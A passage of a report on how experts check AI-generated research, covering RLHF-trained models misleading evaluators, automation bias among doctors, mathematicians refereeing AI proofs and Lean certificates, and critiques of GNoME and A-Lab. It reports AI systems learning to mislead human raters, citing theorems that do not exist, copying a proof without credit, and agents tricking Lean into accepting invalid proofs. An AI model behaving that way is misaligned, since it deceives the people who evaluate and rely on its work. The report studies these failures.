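The students made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' ability or the time limit. More time would probably have helped with the text questions, because the correct answers came from groups of people who had no time limit. An automatic detector that searched for signs of deception in the internal activity of the study's models did little better than guessing, although it was almost perfect on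 a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training procedure cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the text. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded right.

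Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, using the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

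The flaw does not invalidate the measurements of human error, since people did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, but it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. However, the flawed setup closely resembles the rating of untested research ideas. The reward models were not given the text that would have settled the question, and experts who rate untested hypotheses also lack the decisive evidence. Training a system on those ratings, as some developers already do, may therefore produce ideas that sound better without being better. Nobody has yet shown this by testing research ideas generated before and after such training.

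Even without further training, a system can drift toward ideas with hidden flaws. If it generates thousands of ideas and keeps those an LLM judge scores highest, it selects for anything that raises the score, including flaws the judge can't detect. Experts who favor the same qualities will also find those flaws hard to see.

The best-supported remedy is to reward the real outcome where one is available. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people much less often.

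### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

An expert who could spot an error may fail to look for it because a machine has approved the work. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence *automation bias*. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones,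 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in 54.5% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 17.7% when it was right. So the experts were least reliable when the AI needed correcting. The same could happen when experts see only the candidates that an AI system has ranked highest. Recording their own verdict before seeing the AI's could reduce the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

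That experiment used simulated suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. A more reliable system would mislead them less often, but it would also give them less reason to stay alert.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study that measured the performance of 223 health professionals with and without AI. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a problem for research ideas, which are very hard to verify. Explanations from the system do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

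The people who benefit most from AI advice may also be the most vulnerable to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Much of that gain disappeared when the lists were biased.

Experts could defer more when they are tired, since accepting a suggestion takes less effort than checking it. There is little evidence for this. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* reported an overwhelming mental load, which may have affected their judgements, but their reports don't show how many extra errors a tired expert makes.

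Professionals sometimes ignore good advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. It also cites work suggesting that AI tools bring larger benefits when doctors are trained to use them.

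A randomised trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied wholesale from a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about routine use, but the comparison covered all the notes together, so it can't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

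## What happens when mathematicians check machine-written proofs?

Mathematicians who judge proofs have an advantage over reviewers of research proposals because most of the evidence they need is on the page. A competent reader can determine whether a proof establishes its theorem without running an experiment. Several teams have recorded what mathematicians found when they read large numbers of AI-written proofs.

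### Answers to open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and an online database records which are still open. In *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 700 of the problems listed as open to an agent built on Google's Gemini model. An AI verifier rejected most of the agent's answers. Mathematicians read the rest and reached a clear verdict on 200.

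| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row have valid proofs, but they answer questions Erdős can't have meant to ask. For example, a written problem may leave out a condition that any specialist would assume, and without it the answer may be trivial. Since 50 of the 63 valid proofs had this fault, checking the logic alone would have raised the share of worthwhile answers only from 6.5% to 21%. Filtering out those 50 depended on readers who understood what each problem was meant to ask.

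Only some of the 13 remaining answers were new theorems. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) credits the agent with solving four open problems on its own. Most of the others already had answers in the literature, which the database had missed. The same has happened with other systems. According to Liu, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 397 in January 2026, but the problem turned out to be from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

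The 6.5% is more useful than the 1.9% you get by dividing 13 by 700, because it describes the pool that the mathematicians faced. They had to read about 15 answers for each one that was worth having. The 1.9% doesn't measure how often the agent succeeded, because people read only the answers that the AI verifier had passed, and any good answers among the other 500 or so went uncounted. The 13 also include problems that somebody had already solved, which should not have been among the 700.

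Later projects have attempted more problems with less human reading of the results. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to extract about 3,800 open problems from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science, then ran a proof-writing system on each. The system flagged 485 answers as promising, and the team counts 214 problems as solved. However, 210 of that total is an estimate based partly on LLM assessments. The team checked the other four solutions carefully and had the source papers' authors confirm them, although for two of the four those authors reviewed only the main idea. Nobody systematically read the answers that the system had not flagged. The failures the team found resembled those in the Erdős study and included proofs of weaker statements and rediscoveries of known results.

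Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, instead studied a few hard problems closely. They and two other specialists in Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space, chose five research problems. A language model wrote the proofs, which fill about a hundred pages in the published version, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked and edited them, fixing some minor mistakes. They report that many of the model's claimed solutions survived checking. Since they chose which outputs to pursue, the five successes don't give a success rate either. Checking a proof requires knowing the definitions and the local literature, which is partly why they worked on Banach spaces, so what they could verify helped determine what they asked the model to prove.

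### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses questions whose answers mathematicians have already proved but not yet published, which avoids doubt over whether a problem is really open. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the systems themselves in May and June 2026, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system returned no answer to one problem, which left 39 solutions.

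The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that referees would not know which system had written each solution. They then invited 30 mathematicians, three for each problem, to a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them refereed each solution, and an editorial board used their reports to give it one of four grades. An essentially flawless solution had only stylistic faults. A solution that needed minor revisions could contain a mathematical error, but only if the referee was so confident that a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction. Major revisions meant that the flaw would take significant work to repair, and rejection meant that it was unclear whether the strategy could be saved.

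| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Abouzaid and colleagues count the top two grades as a pass. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its results may understate what it could do.

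Referees sometimes passed incomplete answers. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities $p$ for which a certain inequality about weighted sums always holds. The contributors had proved it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, and they suspected that settling the whole range might be as hard as proving a conjecture open for almost forty years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values and found counterexamples for most values above one third. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

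The referees agreed closely. The editors' summaries make the individual recommendations clear for 24 of the solutions, and the referees were unanimous on 22 of those. The other two disagreements did not affect whether the solution passed. In one, a referee called the solution flawless and another wanted minor revisions. In the other, the referees debated whether a solution with a major gap deserved rejection or major revisions.

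This is far better than the 56% agreement among reviewers in the 2024 ideation study, where chance would have given 50%. The two figures are not on the same scale, and the summaries may leave out some minor differences. The referees were also at the same meeting and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to reach their own judgements. Still, the difference is large, partly because when one referee finds a counterexample to a lemma, the others can check it and will have to agree. The line between minor and major revisions was also unusually concrete, because it depended on whether referees would need to see the correction.

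Referees who agreed that a solution was correct could all have missed the same mistake, and the study did not re-examine the accepted solutions. One referee found no mathematical error in a solution to Problem 6 but called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### What the referees caught

The AI systems often gave meticulous detail for the routine parts of an argument and little for the hardest step. One solution to Problem 8 covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books. Ordinary readers in Park and colleagues' experiment usually failed to notice this kind of omission, but the First Proof referees knew which step was difficult and therefore where to look.

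Citations made some of the gaps harder to see. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 5, the same system cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

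Referees also found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the solutions. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently settled. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them did not cite it, even though they reused his diagram labels, and ProofCouncil followed him line by line in places. All three solutions passed because the organisers had told referees not to rate a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

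Schwartz himself was apparently one of the referees who noticed the copying. The editors describe a referee "whose identity can be deduced from the review" who was shocked that a solution cited two older papers on the subject but not his own. Few journals could expect to have the uncredited author as a referee, and another reader might have judged the same proof both correct and original.

### The third batch

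The organisers released the results of a third batch on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. Two or three referees again judged each solution, this time on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system scored zero if it declined to answer, so a bad proof could do worse than silence, which discourages systems from wasting referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results:

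| System | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (uses Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege submitted answers to only five of the problems, and three were correct. This looks worse than MerLean's result in a contest scored by problems solved, but someone who has to read the proofs might prefer a system that leaves a problem unanswered when it can't solve it.

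ProofCouncil earned passing grades on six problems in June and nine in October. The problems and the grading were different in October, so the increase doesn't measure its progress precisely. But a reader filtering its October solutions had a much easier job than the mathematicians in the Erdős study, where 6.5% of the answers were worth having.

### What a formal check settles

Formal verification removes much of the reading needed to check a proof. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem is correct, a guarantee no referee can match for an argument of several hundred pages.

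Formalisation can also help the author. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a long paper submitted to a number theory journal, whose author was advised to formalise the argument first. Several months of work with AI coding agents exposed a gap, and the proof failed.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, distinguish three layers of verification. *Derivational validity* means that the proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms; the kernel checks this. *Representational fidelity* means that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians wanted to answer. *Epistemic significance* covers whether the result is new and matters. The 50 technically correct answers in the Erdős study had the first property but not the second. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, likewise warn that a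 translation into formal language can compile and have a valid proof but change the meaning of the original.

Such changes can be very small. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, or about 74%. Kallel and El Louadi describe a detail in the project that formalised its proof. The argument bounded the density of any packing inside a ball of radius $r$ by

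$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r}$$

The intended statement was that a single constant $c$ works for every packing. The project proved that every packing has some constant $c$, which may differ between packings. This is weaker, because without a common constant there may be no radius at which the bound is useful for all packings. Both statements use the same formula, and the kernel cannot check which one the mathematicians intended.

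Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could ever formally prove that a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would need the question in formal terms too, and someone would then have to judge whether that second translation was faithful, which is the original problem again. The argument is sound, but it proves less than they claim. It rules out a formal proof of fidelity, but it doesn't rule out a fallible judgement by a machine, and human judgement is fallible too. Experiments are needed to show whether AI models can judge fidelity as well as specialists.

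### A small amount of difficult reading

In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean certificate. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised them. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this work a person would still have to read.

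| | August 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs, checked by the kernel | 20.6 MB |
| Formal statements, for people to audit | 55.6 KB |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| Theorem statements | 38 |
| Custom definitions used in those statements | 218 |

Lean had reduced what people had to read to about a quarter of one percent of the material. But the statements were not easy to read, because they relied on 218 definitions written for the release instead of those in Lean's shared library, which many people have examined. The statement of one result about a problem used in cryptography had its own definitions of Turing machines (idealised computers) and of NP, a basic class of computational problems. If one of these definitions is slightly wrong, the kernel will still accept the proof, but the theorem will not be about what its title describes.

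The release's records describe the development as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may still have read the statements.

Kallel and El Louadi's main example of confusion over machine-written proofs is OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in an algebra built from it. Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups did not satisfy one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI disputed this, others questioned whether the critic's institution existed, and some participants asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, according to Kallel and El Louadi, no qualified specialist had publicly explained what the 223 lines of the formal statement mean.

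This is good evidence that people can still dispute a proof after it has been certified, but a poor example of a doubtful translation. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel had already checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critic was wrong on that point. A useful audit would have looked at the statement's other custom definitions, such as those of the algebra and of when two algebras count as the same.

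Experts can audit machine-written proofs. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem used in a famous result on quantum computing. A co-author of the original paper then helped the team check the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms, for weakened conclusions or unwanted assumptions.

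The auditor may not need to know Lean. On a collaborative platform described in *Prove2Me* (2026), an AI agent receives only the formal statement and its definitions, and translates them back into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the original wording, which the agent was not given and so can't simply repeat. The agent could still mistranslate the code in a way that happens to hide a fault, but the method lets many more mathematicians do the audit. That partly answers Kallel and El Louadi's worry that very few people understand both the relevant mathematics and Lean.

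The audit is quickest when a question needs no custom definitions. Lean's library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. He had worked with Anthropic's Claude, and Liu puts the formal proof at about 17 million lines. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day and several independent checkers accepted it. Two organisations that support Lean and its library then certified both the statement and the proof, without journal refereeing. So the time people need depends less on the length of the proof than on how much of the statement is new.

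### Whether a result is new and whether it matters

A correct proof of the intended statement may still add little. Liu cites the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude in July 2026, as a result that is more famous than it is interesting to specialists. The conjecture concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Liu wrote.

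Novelty is harder to establish than correctness because the evidence may be unpublished. After the August release, researchers raised the possibility that some key ideas came from their own unpublished work. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore requires auditors to examine the historical claims made for each result, which Lean does not check, along with the informal account and the assumptions behind any imported theorems.

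In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be one unit apart. The proof had no comparable Lean certificate, but nine mathematicians published a shorter, checked version on the day of the announcement and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the proof worthy of a top journal. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this quick acceptance with the quarrel over the Connes result, and attribute the difference to the people who read and explained the proof. With only two cases to compare, the subject may matter as much as the readers, since the unit distance problem takes one sentence to state and the Connes conjecture takes pages of definitions.

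### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, far too many for that kind of attention. Some run to 170–200 pages, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), and the repository's catalogue of formal proofs lists their review status as "unchecked". The manuscripts list OpenAI as their author and name no individuals.

Liu estimates that about half of the release was unverified when it came out. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Liu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI soon revised fourteen more manuscripts. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the others in a few days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI checking agent Liu helped develop, found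 mistakes in all eleven preprints it was tested on. Many mistakes in proofs can be repaired, so the theorems may still be true, but the manuscripts without a formal proof need careful reading.

OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. The August release had given no such figure, and Kallel and El Louadi had complained that outsiders could not calculate a success rate without one. The 372 families of results would be about 9% of 4,000, but that rate has the same weakness as 13 out of 700 until someone checks the unverified half and finds out which results are new.

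### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

The harshest criticism of the release came from the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they had opposed formal verification, arguing that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying and reusing it. A long mechanical proof that nobody reads, they argued, never goes through that process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts. They say that producing a proof now costs almost nothing, while understanding one still takes scarce human attention, and they accuse OpenAI of expecting mathematicians to work as its unpaid "content moderators".

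They give three reasons why Lean doesn't solve the problem, even for the 162 papers that they say it had verified. Their best one concerns definitions. Euler's formula says that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces satisfy

$$V - E + F = 2$$

Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, holds for the solids he had in mind, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians took about a century to find the definition that excludes such cases. An AI model that formalises an open problem can choose a similarly flawed definition in a few seconds, and the proof checker will still accept the proof. In the Erdős study, most of the valid proofs answered the wrong question. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann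 hypothesis the same month their paper appeared.

DeMillo and Lipton's second reason is that Lean, like other software, has bugs. In the summer of 2026, people and AI agents looking for weaknesses in Lean got it to accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker missed the error too. These failures are a reason to repair the checkers and run several of them. DeMillo and Lipton don't identify any proof in OpenAI's release that depends on such a bug. A proof that several repaired checkers accept is still much safer than one that a few referees have read.

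Knowing that a theorem is true has some value, contrary to their final argument that a correct proof is useless if nobody can understand it. For example, Miller's fast test for prime numbers was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A proof of that hypothesis would remove the condition, even if nobody could understand the proof. Machine-written proofs can also be made easier to understand. Mathematicians have already explained the unit distance proof, and *What the Machine Invented* searches the October manuscripts for techniques that people could reuse.

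The complaint about attention is harder to dismiss. DeMillo and Lipton weaken it by insisting that mathematicians have no obligation to read any of the manuscripts. People who are free to ignore a release are not its moderators. But ignoring the manuscripts has drawbacks too. DeMillo and Lipton quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a subject by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating proofs. Someone working on one of the 372 families must now either check OpenAI's manuscript or risk spending a year on a solved problem.

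DeMillo and Lipton propose that OpenAI choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so AI results would face no special barrier. This would make OpenAI do some of the explaining and limit the number of results to what its staff can understand, though a talk is a poor way to find an error deep in a long proof.

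### Other views of cheap proofs

Kallel and El Louadi think the 1979 paper was right that unread proofs don't produce belief, but wrong to conclude that mechanical checking was futile. They propose that someone with expertise in the subject should formally certify each statement, under their own name and preferably for pay. Journals would name the certifier, which they now rarely do for referees, so readers would at least know whether a person had looked at the statement.

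In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as trusting an authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He thinks mathematicians develop their intuition by doubting claims and trying to refute them, so a certificate can replace a sceptical reader's verdict but not what the reader learns by reaching it. This is a good reason for mathematicians to keep reading proofs, but not a reason for anyone else to wait for them before using a theorem.

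Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, accepts that machines can now produce valid proofs at scale and asks what is left for mathematicians to decide. He argues that mathematicians used to assume a hard theorem was usually important, so they could avoid discussing what they valued. Now that proofs are easy to produce, the community has to say openly which questions are worth asking, and it may reasonably change its mind about how much it values a proof. Experts would then filter results more by taste than by correctness. If so, they may agree much less than the First Proof referees did, because those referees gave the greatest weight to correctness and did not have to decide which theorems deserved attention.

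### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Liu recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Critics disputed whether the formal statement accurately expressed the informal one, and who deserved credit for the proof.

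The result's importance was also open to question. Liu considers the version without an outside force harder and more interesting. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version in November, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. The September certificate did not help answer any of these questions, which required people who knew the equations and the earlier work on them.

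## What has expert scrutiny shown about AI discoveries in chemistry, materials and biology?

A chemist who doubts a claimed new material needs a measurement and someone to interpret it correctly, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by rereading it. Experts have found serious errors in how AI teams interpreted their results. Laboratory tests have also shown that many of the candidates experts choose don't work.

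### GNoME's crystals

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system that predicts crystal structures, had found 2.2 million new ones. It classed about 380,000 of these as stable, meaning it calculated that they would not break down into other compounds. The DeepMind researchers called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity.

Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), checked some of the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They looked for obvious faults in the first 250 entries of a detailed list of about 2,000, then drew ten compounds at random from the full database of 384,870. All ten had structures already known from other compounds, although usually with a different symmetry. The sample is tiny, but this result makes it unlikely that less than about 70% of the database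 has structures that were already known.

A new compound can have a known structure, and Cheetham and Seshadri count such compounds as discoveries. Their sample therefore suggests that GNoME found few new types of structure, which is a weaker criticism than saying that its compounds already exist.

The critics' main objection to GNoME concerns how the calculations treat similar atoms. In the predicted compound TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium have the same charge and are almost the same size. GNoME gives each metal its own set of positions in the crystal, which makes the structure look new. In a real sample, the two metals would almost certainly share positions at random, giving the crystal the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. The calculations miss this because they describe matter at absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours random mixing at the temperatures used to make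 such compounds.

Artificial ordering seems to be widespread in the predictions. It lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri counted the symmetry types of all 384,870 predictions. The four most common types all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for about a third of the predictions. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of those crystals.

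About 11% of the entries also contain highly radioactive elements, including actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Cheetham and Seshadri found no strikingly novel compound, though they expect the database to contain some. They also say GNoME's overall compositions are credible, which gives them confidence in the underlying method.

*jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous scientific discovery, reports that outside teams have made 736 of GNoME's structures, or about one for every 500 that the system classed as stable. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this ratio is not a success rate. The book says the teams made them after the announcement, but *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials science, says several hundred predicted structures already existed when GNoME's predictions were published.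 If chemists made a crystal without knowing about the prediction, their success supports GNoME's accuracy but doesn't show that its list helped anyone.

### A-Lab's syntheses

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a group at Berkeley reported results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted compounds. According to Chemistry World, A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%). It made two more with human help.

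A-Lab's robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded each product's X-ray scattering pattern. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target compound. A synthesis counted as a full success if the target made up more than half of the sample, which is a low standard in this field.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon complained on social media of "very serious problems" with the analysis. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined all 43 claimed compounds and found at least one error, and in some cases more, in the analysis of 35 of the 36 that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

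| Error | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error is the one that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's predictions. For example, five of A-Lab's compounds are ordered versions of lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. For another compound, an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the predicted ordering would have produced an extra diffraction peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements started at 10° and could not have detected it.

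A-Lab's analysis mostly tested whether the target could explain the pattern, and did too little to check whether a known compound explained it equally well. An overall fit score can't replace that comparison, because a missing peak may rule out the predicted structure even when it is so small that it hardly changes the score. A chemist who knows the likely alternatives will look for that peak.

Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab correctly made three of its 58 targets, or 5%. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so they conclude that A-Lab discovered no new materials. That conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they worked from numbers recovered from published plots and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. For some phosphates containing calcium, they say they can't tell from the data whether A-Lab made the target. It is safer to conclude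 that A-Lab had not demonstrated any new material, although its paper claimed 41.

The A-Lab group conceded that its system fell short of human standards, but still described it as "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues also reject this claim, because in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data are also consistent with A-Lab having failed to make the target. The A-Lab group also argued that the known compounds were new to A-Lab because its training data had not included them. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction method, but it doesn't justify the phrase "novel materials" in the paper's title.

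In January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, the authors published a correction. According to *jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*, they reduced the count to 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The corrected count is still twelve times the three that Leeman and colleagues accept.

### Chemists choosing molecules

Drug companies have long asked medicinal chemists to remove unpromising molecules from lists, and molecules designed by AI now need the same review. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) found that chemists were inconsistent in which compounds they rejected.

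Natasja Brooijmans and her colleagues at the drug company Novartis later analysed how chemists had chosen fragments for a screening collection. Fragments are small molecules that can serve as starting points for drugs. Chemistry World reports that individual chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of the fragments, and 45% on average. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, accepting 1% and rejecting 7%.

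Some of this disagreement is only about strictness. A chemist who accepts 7% of the molecules and one who accepts 97% can give the same verdict on at most 10% of them, even if both would rank the set in the same order. Asking chemists which of two molecules is better would avoid differences in strictness, but the acceptance rates don't show how much disagreement would remain.

Reviewers who reject slightly more than half of the molecules they see will agree on rejections more often than on acceptances, even if they choose at random. If 19 reviewers each accepted 45% at random, three-quarters of them would agree to reject a molecule about ten times as often as to accept one. The gap between the 7% and the 1% therefore doesn't by itself show that chemists recognise bad molecules more easily than good ones.

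Chemists may also agree to reject a molecule because it is unfamiliar to all of them. Lowe (2015) writes that chemists, himself included, start by rejecting features they have good reason to fear and end up rejecting features they don't recognise. His best example is metformin, a widely used diabetes drug that is a small, odd-looking, nitrogen-rich molecule from a class few chemists have explored. Lowe is sure that this caution eliminates too many useful compounds, but we can't estimate how many from one drug.

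The case for involving chemists is stronger once a test has produced results. In high-throughput screening, laboratories automatically test large collections of molecules. Some molecules appear active only because they interfere with the test, and others act on so many targets that they would make poor drugs. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* reports that many published discoveries from screening are probably such errors, and argues that biologists should work with medicinal chemists from the start. An AI system trained on these results without this check would learn to propose similar false positives.

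### Co-Scientist's drugs

The Co-Scientist results are more convincing than A-Lab's, because several of the drugs Co-Scientist proposed clearly inhibited leukaemia cells. The expert ratings of its ideas are weaker evidence. They averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher than the three AI models it was compared with. Gottweis and colleagues call the raters independent in a figure caption, but according to the main text, these experts, who knew the problems well, had also set the research goals used in the comparison.

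The three drugs that succeeded in the first leukaemia test already had some evidence in their favour. One of them, binimetinib, was effective at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. However, an earlier clinical trial had found that it had limited benefit on its own in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients, in whom it may work better, but the trial shows that a drug that kills cells in a dish at very low doses can still have limited benefit in patients.

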